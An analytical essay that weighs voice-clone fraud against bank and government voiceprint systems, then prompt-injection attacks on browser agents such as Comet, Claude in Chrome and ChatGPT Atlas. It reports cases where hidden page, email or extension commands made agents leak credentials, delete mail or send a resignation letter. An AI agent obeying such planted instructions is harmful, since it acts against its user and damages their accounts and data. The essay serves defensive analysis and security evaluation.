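In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter for Vice, used a free online service to clone his own voice from about five minutes of speech. He then called Lloyds Bank, entered his date of birth and played the clone, as he describes in his Vice article *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*. The bank's system rejected several attempts before it accepted one. Cox could then see his balance and recent transactions and transfers.

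Three weeks later, a journalist at Guardian Australia got into his own Centrelink account using his customer reference number and a clone of his voice made from four minutes of speech. The Guardian did not report how many attempts he made. In April, a Wall Street Journal reporter fooled the voice check for her credit card.

All three reporters cloned their own voices, so they already knew the personal details and could make as many clean recordings as they liked. They showed that a clone could succeed, but a criminal working from a stranger's voicemail greeting might succeed much less often. The difference is smaller for people with hours of speech online, such as podcasters and politicians. Cox concluded that most customers were probably still better off with voice recognition, because fraud with synthetic voices was rare and the system protected them against more common kinds of fraud.

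Lloyds made a similar argument. It told Vice that it knew of the threat and was deploying countermeasures, but had not seen anyone use a synthetic voice to defraud its customers. It was confident that voice offered "higher levels of security than traditional knowledge-based authentication methods", meaning questions about things the customer should know. Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, also defended its system. According to YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition*, the agency's head, Hank Jongen, responded that it could continually assess risks and update its processes.

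### What voiceprints save and what an impostor could reach

The Australian Taxation Office has given the clearest figures for the value of voice recognition. Biometric Update's *Australian Tax Office has collected 3.4 million voiceprints as government embraces biometrics* reported that the system had shortened the average enquiry by 48 seconds and had verified more than 4.8 million interactions by 2018. Together, these figures imply a saving of 64,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 38 people. This probably overstates the saving, because some of the interactions took place in the tax office's app, where no staff were waiting.

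Centrelink had more to gain. If 56,000 calls a day were also 48 seconds shorter, Centrelink would save about 750 staff hours a day, roughly the work of 100 full-time staff, and callers would save the same amount of time.

Banks also valued voice recognition as a defence. HSBC UK (2021) announced that its system had stopped almost £249 million of attempted fraud in a year and that reported telephone banking fraud had fallen by half. It also said that the system had identified 43,000 fraudulent calls and protected £981 million since its introduction. That is nearly £23,000 per call, which looks more like the money in the accounts than the amount thieves would have stolen. But saving even a fraction of the £981 million would have been a good reason to keep the system.

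HSBC's figures date from before voice cloning became cheap. The bank assured customers that fraudsters "can't replicate someone's voice" four years after the BBC reporter's twin had replicated his. It also kept a library of known fraudsters' voiceprints and checked new callers against it. Cloning weakens this defence too, because a fraudster who uses a cloned voice never gives the bank a sample of their own.

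Someone impersonating a Centrelink customer could see payment records and bank details and order replacement healthcare and concession cards. The customer number offers little protection, because Centrelink prints it on letters that someone could find in the rubbish. At Lloyds, Cox saw information but did not report moving any money. A criminal could still use such information, for example by calling the customer, pretending to be the bank and mentioning a recent payment to sound convincing. Some banks also let customers transfer money by telephone.

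If an hour of staff time costs $50, saving 48 seconds on a call saves about 67 cents, so one impostor who did $10,000 of harm would cancel the savings from roughly 15,000 calls. Whether voice recognition passes the switch-off threshold therefore depends on a very small share of calls. However, the calculation should count only impostors whom the fallback would have stopped, and it must include losses that fall on customers.

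David Shoebridge, an Australian senator, argued after the Centrelink demonstration that the government used such technology mainly to cut costs and that Centrelink's clients almost always suffered as a result. His criticism is too harsh, because voiceprints also save clients time on the phone and are optional. But few clients could have judged the risk when they enrolled.

### The weaknesses of PINs and security questions

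If an owner switched voice recognition off, most callers would go back to PINs and security questions, and criminals can buy or look up many of the answers. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, told KQED that people's Social Security numbers, addresses and driving licence numbers were "readily available". KQED's *Why Does My Bank Want My Voice to Login?* gives this as the reason banks started asking for voices.

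The US Social Security Administration has reached a similar view of security questions. Its *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025) said that about 40% of Social Security direct deposit fraud was associated with someone calling to change bank details, and that asking identifying questions over the phone was "no longer enough to prevent fraud".

Identity questions also keep out genuine customers. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026) describes an older New Zealander who called her bank in August 2025 about her statements. She failed the questions, lost access to online banking and said the experience made her feel like a scammer. Manual checks can be slow too. Staff at Michigan State University Federal Credit Union used to take three to five minutes to verify a caller, according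 to McDonald (2026).

A customer cannot replace a cloned voice the way they can replace a leaked PIN. The tax office lets people delete a voiceprint and record a new one if their voice has changed, but a new voiceprint of an unchanged voice would match the old clone just as well.

A bank that replaced voice authentication with security questions to keep out cloned voices might therefore suffer more fraud overall. It would need a better fallback, such as a code from the customer's banking app, or limits on what anyone can do by phone. Both options inconvenience customers who have no smartphone or live far from a branch, and they may be the most likely to call.

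### Evidence of fraud since the demonstrations

Criminals have since used synthetic voices against financial institutions. *When the voice on the phone isn't your member*, published by America's Credit Unions, reports that a Michigan credit union installed AI call screening in 2024 and identified $2.57 million of "fraud exposure" from deepfake calls in a single year. This figure is the money at risk rather than the money lost, and it is unclear whether the callers were trying to deceive a voiceprint system or the staff.

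A Michigan credit union responded to deepfakes by adding technology from Pindrop that analyses callers' voices. American Banker's *Michigan credit union blocks fraud with deepfake detection* reports that the system shortened authentication by an average of 58 seconds per call and that customer satisfaction rose immediately. An owner whose existing checks take several minutes can therefore make authentication both faster and more secure.

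Figures for the whole industry are less reliable. Goldstein and Sattar, who work for a company that sells fraud detection, say that voice fraud in banking rose by about 30% in 2025 and that attacks with synthetic voices on financial institutions grew about twentyfold in 2024. The twentyfold growth is hard to interpret without the starting number. In data from the same period, about one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent. Goldstein and Sattar say that many institutions still see deepfake voice fraud as an emerging threat.

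American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports on a spring 2025 survey of 125 executives in banking, credit unions and payments. A third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes as a result. Another 47% were preparing for such attacks, and 20% had no formal plan.

Many of the most alarming examples of deepfake fraud have little to do with voiceprints. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were deepfakes. The fraud involved no voice authentication. Global totals for "deepfake-enabled fraud" can include many such cases. To decide about voiceprints, a bank needs to know how many of the callers its system accepted were clones. This is hard to find out because a successful clone looks like an ordinary call in the bank's records until the customer complains.

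Lee argued that most people had little to fear, because criminals prefer easy methods and few customers have enough speech online to make a convincing clone. The second reason is much weaker now. The American broker Charles Schwab warns its clients in *The Evolution of AI Fraud* (2026) that scammers can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. The first reason may still hold where a criminal can simply buy the answers to the security questions.

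### When a second check helps

Most defenders of voice recognition now present it as one check among several. Adam Gill of Stearns Bank told American Banker that banks should keep using biometrics and keep combining something the customer knows, something the customer has and something the customer is. How much protection this gives depends on whether a caller must pass every check or only one.

Suppose a clone passes a bank's voice check 30% of the time, and an impostor can answer the security questions half the time. Genuine customers fail the voice check on 5% of calls and the questions on 10%. If the results of the two checks are independent, the bank's choices look like this:

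| What the caller must pass | Impostor gets in | Impostor who has bought the answers gets in | Genuine customer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| Voice | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Either one | 65% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Both | 15% | 30% | 14.5% |

Accepting either a voice match or correct answers to security questions is very convenient but less secure than using questions alone. Many voice systems work roughly like this. Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* explains that the bank can ask security questions if the system does not recognise a customer, so an impostor who knows the answers would not need a clone. In practice, such a bank may do better than the table suggests if staff treat a failed voice match as a warning and ask harder questions. HSBC's 43,000 identified calls are some evidence that a mismatch can expose a fraudster.

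Requiring a second check as well as the voice is safer, but it adds nothing against an impostor who has already bought the answers. Lloyds also asks for a date of birth and Centrelink for a customer number, but a determined criminal can find either without much effort.

A physical device makes a better second check, because a criminal cannot obtain it from leaked data. Finextra's *Santander introduces voice and phone ID authentication for UK phone banking* describes a system designed to recognise the customer's phone as well as the voice. Schwab says its system examines the network and device a call comes from, and checks the background noise for signs of a recording. These checks require no effort from honest callers, although a customer who borrows a phone may still have to answer questions.

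Another option is to limit what a voice can unlock. Charles Schwab's *Schwab voice ID Service* notes that clients may still need a PIN for higher-risk transactions, and Chase may ask security questions depending on what the caller wants. With these extra checks, an impostor might hear an account balance but could not move the money. This seems a good use for a convenient, moderately reliable check, provided the bank remembers that balances and bank details are also useful to criminals.

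### What the owners decided

In November 2026, Services Australia still let callers use a voiceprint instead of both a PIN and security questions. On its web page, last updated on 9 November, the agency assures callers that the system recognises impostors and recordings. It gave the same assurance in 2023, just after a journalist had got past the system. The agency may have improved its detection since then, but it does not tell customers whether it has, and the page contains no warning about cloned voices. Customers can have their voiceprint deleted, but the agency keeps the original recording.

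The Australian Taxation Office also kept its system, which more than 7.1 million people had used by early 2023. Its *Privacy notice* (2026) says that callers who don't enrol must answer a series of questions every time they call. The office also creates some voiceprints to deal with suspected unauthorised access to tax records. Voice recognition can therefore be worth keeping for investigations even if its owner no longer trusts it to verify callers.

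Lloyds still tells customers that because each voice is unique, only they can use theirs to access their account information. On the same page, it advises people who speak with a synthesiser not to use the service, because several machines may have the same voice. The bank therefore recognises that an artificial voice can be a security risk, but it mentions this only to customers who need one to speak.

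Schwab makes the strongest claim, telling clients in June 2026 that deepfakes may trick the human ear but are "no match for sophisticated technology". It has published no test results to support this. Its checks on the device and the network would make its system harder to defeat than the one Cox tested, partly because the system relies less on the voice.

Wells Fargo is more cautious. It told KQED that a customer's voice by itself would never open an account, and its *Voice Verification* says that the voiceprint works "in combination with other identifiable information". Callers cannot tell from this whether the other information is a registered phone or a date of birth. A bank has reason to keep such details from criminals, but without them customers cannot compare one bank's "layered" system with another's.

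Some banks adopted voice recognition after the demonstrations. Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions* covers a 2024 decision by a bank that received more than 11,000 calls a day and wanted to answer them faster. Other banks have had to answer public questions about the safety of voice recognition. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (October 2026), Italian banks described the countermeasures they were using against cloned voices. No bank appears to have announced giving up voice authentication because of cloning. Some may have dropped it quietly, since a bank gains little by advertising that its old system was weak.

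Amazon withdrew Connect Voice ID, an addition to its call-centre service that it had launched in 2021. It stopped accepting new customers on 20 May 2025 and scheduled support to end on 20 May 2026. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports no reason from Amazon. Simon Marchand, a fraud and biometrics consultant, blamed the withdrawal on insufficient investment and said Amazon lacked the expertise to develop the technology.

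Cloning may have made that investment more expensive, but Amazon does not seem to have concluded that voice authentication no longer worked. It recommended Pindrop, which also authenticates callers by voice, and gave customers a way to take their stored voiceprints with them. Regardless of how they viewed the risk, companies that used the product had a year to switch suppliers or stop using voice authentication.

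Microsoft, which owns Nuance, instead announced voice authentication for Dynamics 365 Contact Center, its call-centre software, on 13 August 2026, with a public preview from the end of that month. According to Microsoft's *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026), the system can identify callers whether they are speaking to a person or to an AI agent. One-time passwords and security questions are optional additions, so each company that buys the software must decide whether a voice alone is enough. An AI agent may be less likely than an experienced clerk to notice something odd about a caller.

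### The case against voice, and what the rules require

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in Washington on 22 July 2025 that accepting a voiceprint as authentication was "a crazy thing to still be doing", since AI had "fully defeated" it (Fortune, 2025). He also warned of an impending fraud crisis. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, replied that this "might be something we can think about partnering on" (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*), but she did not say that banks should stop accepting voiceprints.

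Altman is right about a system that accepts anyone with a matching voice and an easily discovered number. His statement is less convincing for a bank that also recognises the customer's phone, because a fraudster who defeats only one of the two checks cannot get into the account. Jim Mortensen, a fraud adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, accepted that banks had "known for a long time that voice ID is spoofable" but still recommended combining it with other checks. He expected a constant contest between fraudsters and suppliers. If he is right, an owner who keeps voice authentication will have to keep updating and retesting the detector for as long as the system runs.

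Two years before Altman spoke, on 4 May 2023, Sherrod Brown, who chaired the US Senate Banking Committee, wrote to six financial companies about voice authentication. Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics* lists them as Bank of America, Charles Schwab, JP Morgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, TD Bank and Wells Fargo. Brown asked what a caller could access after passing the voice check, how often each company reassessed its system, what it was doing about AI in particular, and how it responded when somebody broke into an account.

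The replies did not satisfy Brown. In a letter of 6 July that the Senate Banking Committee (2023) also published, he and three other senators told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, that banks had no "uniform and robust approach" to detecting and preventing such attacks. They asked it to review the risks and act under its existing powers. The bureau had left banks free to use voice authentication, but it had already told Vice that companies would be accountable for "shoddy practices" and that it expected them to follow the law regardless of the technology they used.

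Authorities elsewhere have also left the choice to banks. Hong Kong's regulator changed its guidelines in the 2010s to let banks identify customers by voice, the South China Morning Post reported at the time. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints, found in a dispute over voice recognition at Halifax that the bank's security setup was primarily a matter for its commercial judgment. It also thought the bank could reasonably decline to discuss its security systems with customers.

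NIST's guidelines of July 2025 are much stricter: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." They permit faces and fingerprints, but only together with a physical device, and the owner must always offer a non-biometric alternative. The guidelines were written for US government systems, so they do not bind Lloyds, Services Australia or an American bank. Centrelink's system would not meet them, both because it relies on voice and because a customer number is not a physical device. Wells Fargo's system would also fail, despite its second check, because the ban on voice has no exception for layered systems.

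NIST allows owners to accept the risk of another weak method, codes sent over the public telephone network, if they meet certain conditions. They must assess the risk, including the risk to users, and acknowledge that it will probably grow. They must also offer a stronger alternative, give users "meaningful notice" of the danger and prepare a plan to replace the method. NIST imposes these duties because users may bear some of the risk but have little understanding of it or control over it.

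An organisation not bound by NIST could apply the same conditions to voice. Services Australia already meets part of one condition, because voiceprints are optional and callers can use a PIN or answer questions instead, though these may be no more secure. To give meaningful notice, it would have to tell callers before they record the phrase that software can imitate their voice and that the agency cannot promise to detect it.

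## Developers of AI agents that use a web browser

A browser agent is a language model that operates a web browser on its user's behalf. Anthropic and OpenAI each released one in 2025, knowing that a hostile web page could sometimes take control of it through an attack called prompt injection, and that they had no complete fix. Both companies warned users about the attack on launch day, whereas banks rarely tell callers that software can imitate their voices.

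### Why prompt injection threatens a browser agent more than a chatbot

A chatbot can plan a menu for a dinner party, and a browser agent can also buy the ingredients. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) gives an example in which the agent finds a grocery shop, fills a basket and places the order. The agent reads a page, chooses an action such as a click, looks at the result and chooses again. It usually works in the user's own browser, so it can use any website where the user is logged in.

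If a text-only chatbot follows a hidden instruction, the user gets a bad answer and may notice, but an agent can carry out the instruction before the user has seen anything. Anthropic said in November 2025 that browsing makes the danger worse because any page, advertisement or embedded document could contain an attack, and because the agent can do many things that an attacker might want, such as filling in forms and downloading files. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the tests of its model Claude Opus 5, adds that one planted text can affect every agent that reads it, so the attacker does not have to choose individual victims.

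Browsers' existing protections are little help. A browser normally keeps websites apart, so that a program on a forum page cannot read the email open in another tab. But an agent has the user's full access to both. Chaikin and Sahib point out in *Agentic Browser Security* that an instruction on the forum page can therefore make the agent open the mailbox. The attacker does not need to control the forum, because anyone can post the instruction there as a comment.

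### Perplexity's repairs to Comet

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, a browser company that was developing its own agent. While studying competitors in July 2025, they found that Comet, the browser of the AI search company Perplexity, passed the text of a page to its model without separating it from the user's request. In their demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarise a forum discussion. Without any further action by the user, an instruction hidden in one of the comments made the agent give away what an attacker needed to take over the user's Perplexity account.

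Brave reported the weakness on 25 July. Perplexity had a first fix ready within two days, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. By 13 August the attack no longer appeared to work, and Brave published its findings a week later. Perplexity said it had worked with Brave to fix the problem, SQ Magazine reported. But when Chaikin and Sahib tested Comet again after publication, they found that Perplexity had not fully mitigated this kind of attack, and they reported it a second time. Willison, a software developer and blogger, described Brave's later finding that Comet would also follow instructions in a screenshot whose text was too faint for a person to see.

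Perplexity reacted much as Cylance had, with a quick repair for the attack that outsiders had demonstrated. Chaikin and Sahib recommended broader changes:

- Separate the user's request from the page, and treat everything on the page as untrusted.
- Check each action that the model proposes against what the user asked for.
- Ask the user before any sensitive action, such as sending an email.
- Keep agent browsing apart from ordinary browsing, so that nobody starts it by accident.

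Brave's advice was sound, though the company had a commercial interest in making a rival look careless. Anthropic's Chrome extension already included user confirmations when it launched six days after Brave's publication, and Anthropic later added a check of each action against the user's request.

### Anthropic's staged release of Claude for Chrome

Anthropic announced its extension Claude in Chrome, then called Claude for Chrome, on 26 August 2025 and offered it to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025), the company had run 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, and attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards. In one successful attack, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer contained a request to delete messages as "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without checking with the user.

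New safeguards, including better standing instructions to the model, reduced the rate to 11.2%. Anthropic measured both rates in an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude asks for permission less often, so pilot users who kept the normal settings had some extra protection. Against a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as text in invisible form fields, the safeguards reduced the rate from 35.7% to 0%.

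Anthropic also restricted what the agent could do. It blocked Claude from websites in several high-risk categories, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. Claude had to ask before publishing content, making a purchase or sharing personal data, and users could withdraw its access to any site. Anthropic wanted testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive, and it advised them not to use Claude on sites with financial, legal or medical information.

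Anthropic said that before a wider release it wanted to consider a broader range of attacks and bring the rates "much closer to zero". It did not say how close, so outsiders could not judge later whether it had met its own condition.

On 24 November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers as a beta. It reported that attacks on its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards from the pilot, and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The improvements included better classifiers, which are separate models that scan incoming material for hidden instructions. The company wrote that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune. It announced no changes to the blocked categories or the confirmations, and set no numerical target for the next stage.

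On 18 December, less than four weeks later, Anthropic extended the beta to its Pro, Team and Enterprise plans. This time it cited months of real-world testing and gave no new attack rate. Company administrators could switch the extension off for everyone, or list the sites where Claude was or was not allowed to work.

Anthropic declared the extension generally available in late August 2026 (GadgetBond, *Claude in Chrome is out of beta*, 27 August 2026), but every paying customer could already use it. The more important change was that users no longer had to approve each action. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes two safeguards that made this possible. "Probes" scan each page or email for likely attacks and warn Claude, which can then check with the user. A classifier compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's request and blocks any that does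 not match. Users can switch automatic approval off, and companies can limit Claude to approved sites. The announcement does not list any blocked categories.

Anthropic said that these defences gave it the confidence to go ahead. On its newest test, attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without the two safeguards and never with them. Against Fable 5, a more capable model, 0.3% succeeded despite both safeguards, all in scenarios that Anthropic considered low-severity. The company had brought the success rate much closer to zero, as it had said it would, but it had also removed a lot of human supervision.

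### Why the published rates do not form one series

It is tempting to read 11.2%, 1.4% and 0% as a steady improvement in one quantity. But Anthropic changed the test each time:

| Published | Test | What the rate counts | Result with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 test cases in 29 scenarios | Attacks in autonomous mode | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | An automated attacker with 100 attempts at each test environment | Attacks that the model encountered | 1.4% (Opus 4.5) |
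| August 2026 | Stronger attacks collected from professional testers | Attacks that the model encountered | 0% (Opus 5), 0.3% (Fable 5) |

Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 through both of the later tests, and the results are the clearest evidence that these tests differ. With the best safeguards of November 2025, attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time on the older of the two and 16.7% of the time on the newer. The rate was higher because the newer test used better attacks, which the model might also face on the open web.

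By then, no attack in the old test succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models, even without the extra safeguards, so the company retired the test as too easy. That result came from Claude Cowork, a related product, and Anthropic had changed the conditions again. The models now reasoned at length before acting, which they had not done in the published November results. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that had judged whether attacks succeeded, was also no longer available. Anthropic had noted in 2025 that this judge might count some failed attacks as successes, so part of the apparent improvement may come from better judging.

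A developer can truthfully report very different attack success rates depending on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. Anthropic reports that when an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, 0.56% of all attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. But at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the scenarios, or about a third. An owner needs the share of scenarios to judge whether a persistent attacker can get in, and the share of attempts if they expect only one attempt per page.

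Results for one kind of task are also a poor guide to another. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every attack in a coding test with 200 attempts, VentureBeat reports. When the same model operated a graphical desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. No attacks had succeeded against its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in a desktop test three months earlier, after which Anthropic promised to develop stronger attacks. Anyone comparing the two desktop results might wrongly conclude that the newer model was far weaker.

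The browser test in the July 2026 system card used 129 environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* emphasised that no attacks succeeded, but this result held only with both layers of safeguards. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for the cheaper Sonnet 5. The 129 environments are also not a random sample of everything attackers might try, because they cannot include attacks that people have yet to invent. Even if they were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of environments (roughly 3 divided by 129, at 95% confidence).

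The tests may also exaggerate the danger. Anthropic calls its assumptions deliberately permissive, since the attackers in some of its tests practise on the same scenarios used for scoring and get many attempts. Real attackers usually know less about their target and risk detection each time they try. The published rates are therefore much more useful for comparing models or safeguards within one test than for forecasting how often users will be harmed.

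### What a success rate means in use

As with repeated tries by a voice clone, a small rate per page can add up to a large risk for someone who uses an agent every day. If each hostile page succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* hostile pages succeeds is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

With *r* = 0.5% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Other rates give the following chances:

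| Success rate per hostile page | After 10 hostile pages | After 100 hostile pages |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 70% | Almost 100% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

These are only the hostile pages an agent visits. An agent used only on a few trusted sites might not encounter 100 of them in years, while one that reads all of its user's incoming email might do so much sooner.

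Assuming that repeated attacks succeed independently of one another again overstates the risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. One strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates are lower, but 63% is still a high chance of a user losing control of a mailbox.

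A developer has to consider the total number of successful attacks across all its users. If each of the 1,000 pilot users had met one hostile page, a rate of 11.2% would have meant about 112 successful attacks. VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that the Chrome Web Store listed 3,000,000 users of the extension. If each of them met one hostile page, even a rate of 0.3% would mean 9,000 successful attacks. A staged release limits the harm while the rate is high, but the total can still grow as the agent becomes safer if the number of users grows faster than the rate falls. More users also give attackers more reason to target the agent.

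### OpenAI's course with ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI started with a much larger group of users. On 21 October 2025 it released ChatGPT Atlas, a complete browser with ChatGPT built in, to Mac users worldwide. People with free accounts could use the browser, but OpenAI offered the agent only as a preview to Plus, Pro and Business customers.

At launch, OpenAI prevented the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions or reaching other programs on the computer. The agent paused on certain sensitive sites, such as those of banks, to make sure the user was watching. Anthropic had blocked its own agent from financial sites altogether two months earlier. OpenAI also offered a logged-out mode, in which the agent could not use the user's accounts. OpenAI had spent thousands of hours on tests in which people played attackers, but it warned that its safeguards "will not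 stop every attack" and told users to weigh the trade-offs themselves.

Several researchers soon manipulated the agent with a few words hidden in a shared document or a clipboard link (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI meanwhile trained a language model to find such attacks. The model proposes an attack and sends it to a simulator, which returns a record of what the agent would do and how it would reason. The model then revises the attack and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. Because outsiders cannot see the agent's reasoning, OpenAI hoped to discover attacks before criminals did.

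OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user asked the Atlas agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against this class of attacks, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and sent the update to all Atlas users.

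In the same post of 22 December, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It described a "rapid response loop" in which each newly discovered attack leads to more training or a change in the safeguards. It also advised users to log the agent out where possible, check every confirmation carefully and avoid broad instructions, such as asking the agent to deal with their email however it saw fit. OpenAI published no attack success rate, so users could not tell how much each round of changes had helped. Anthropic's figures are hard to compare with each other, but outsiders can at least ask questions about them.

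A few comparable figures exist for the underlying models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported results from a Gray Swan test with 28 scenarios, in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against its own Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Although Anthropic published the comparison, government institutes in Britain and the United States helped build the test, which makes it more credible than a purely internal one. The test covered coding, tool use and operating a computer, but did not measure the safeguards that OpenAI had built into Atlas.

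In February 2026 OpenAI introduced two further measures, described in its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). "Elevated Risk" labels appeared on certain features of ChatGPT, Atlas and the coding assistant Codex that connect to the internet. OpenAI said it would remove a label once security had improved enough for general use. This condition is clearer than "much closer to zero" because users can tell from the label whether OpenAI thinks it has met the condition, but OpenAI still decides what counts as enough.

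Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's strongest protection for its browser agent, is an optional setting for people at high risk, such as executives. OpenAI offered it first to organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June 2026. It uses fixed rules to switch off features that an attacker could use to send private data out, so it does not depend on the model recognising an attack. These features include live web access and agent mode, so the browser agent is unavailable while the setting is on.

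OpenAI closed Atlas on 9 August 2026 because it was moving the browser's agent into its ChatGPT desktop app, not because it had decided that browser agents were too dangerous. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* explained the move and directed people who wanted help in Chrome to an extension. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, also saw the closure as a change of strategy rather than a retreat. The new app supports downloads and logging in to accounts, which make the agent more useful but also let a successful attacker do more. The old browser no longer receives updates, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, so anyone who could still open it would have good reason to stop using it.

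### Willison's objection and the case for staged release

Two days before Anthropic announced its pilot, Simon Willison wrote that he expected the whole idea of putting an agent in a browser extension to be "fatally flawed". In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025), he praised Anthropic for being more open about the danger than anyone else he had seen, but called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He found it hard to imagine that releasing such agents without completely reliable protection could be a good idea. He also thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about the risk.

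Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security made a related argument to Nolan in December. He said that testing and repair can catch obvious failures but do not solve the basic problem, which is that nobody has set clear limits on what an agent may do and whose instructions it should follow.

Other companies were already releasing browser agents, and Anthropic regarded such agents as inevitable, so it thought someone should learn how to protect them. It argued that internal tests could not reproduce the variety of sites people visit or the attacks they meet there, and that a small pilot with willing testers would provide this information at limited risk. It also expected confirmations to catch some of the attacks that got past the model. The 11.2% rate was also lower than the rate for an older feature, already available, that let Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen.

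The argument from inevitability is the weakest of these, because a company that releases a product on the grounds that competitors will do so anyway adds to the pressure on those competitors. The argument about learning is better. Anthropic says that it trains its models on a growing library of attacks, including some found by monitoring real use. But it has not published how many came from the pilot, or whether professional testers would have found the same ones.

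Under the cost formula, some tasks don't require the complete protection Willison demands. Suppose an agent saves its user $2 worth of time per task, a successful attack costs $2,000, and the agent otherwise makes no mistakes. The user gains on average as long as fewer than one task in 1,000 ends in a successful attack. If 11.2% of attacks succeed, no more than about one task in 112 can involve a hostile page. If 0.3% succeed, a third of all tasks can. Even the agent of August 2025 might have been worth using for low-stakes tasks on reputable sites.

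But this calculation supports Willison in other respects. It requires the user to estimate how many pages are hostile and how much a successful attack would cost, which few users can do. An emptied bank account or a leaked client file could cost far more than $2,000. Some of that harm would fall on people who never chose to use an agent, such as the senders of confidential emails. And because people can easily do their own browsing, a developer that withdraws a browser agent mainly loses business.

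The fall in attack success rates since 2025 is evidence against Willison's stronger prediction that nobody could build such an agent safely, provided that "safely" allows for some failures. Anthropic improved both the model and the safeguards, and the newest combination of the two resisted attacks that would have beaten the November 2025 agent about one time in six. This does not show that Anthropic was right to give users the agent when the rate was 11.2%, since it might have made the same progress with paid testers. No one has met Willison's standard of complete protection, and OpenAI does not expect to.

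### Attacks through other browser extensions

Several flaws discovered later allowed a type of attack that the published rates do not measure. In April 2026 the browser security company LayerX found that any other extension in a user's Chrome browser could send commands to Claude's extension, because Anthropic's code did not check who was sending them. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reports that LayerX used this to share private files from Google Drive, send emails in the user's name and copy private source code.

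An attacker who can send the model commands as though they came from the user does not need to hide an instruction in a web page and hope that the model mistakes it for the user's. Training the model to distrust web pages would not help much, and a classifier that compares its actions with the user's request might detect no mismatch. But the attack is harder than planting an instruction in a forum comment, because the attacker first has to persuade the user to install a malicious extension.

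LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April. Anthropic replied a day later that it already knew of the problem and was working on it, and on 6 May it released a version that required approval for more actions. LayerX could still take control in some situations by switching the extension into a more permissive mode without the user's consent. In July another company, Manifold Security, described a similar bypass, and Udinmwen (2026) covered it in *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions*. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports within a day and then closed them as resolved. The researchers objected that the company had restricted what extensions could ask Claude to do, but not which extensions could make requests.

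Other developers have the same difficulty. Four weeks after Claude's general release, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Microsoft's Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Anthropic's.

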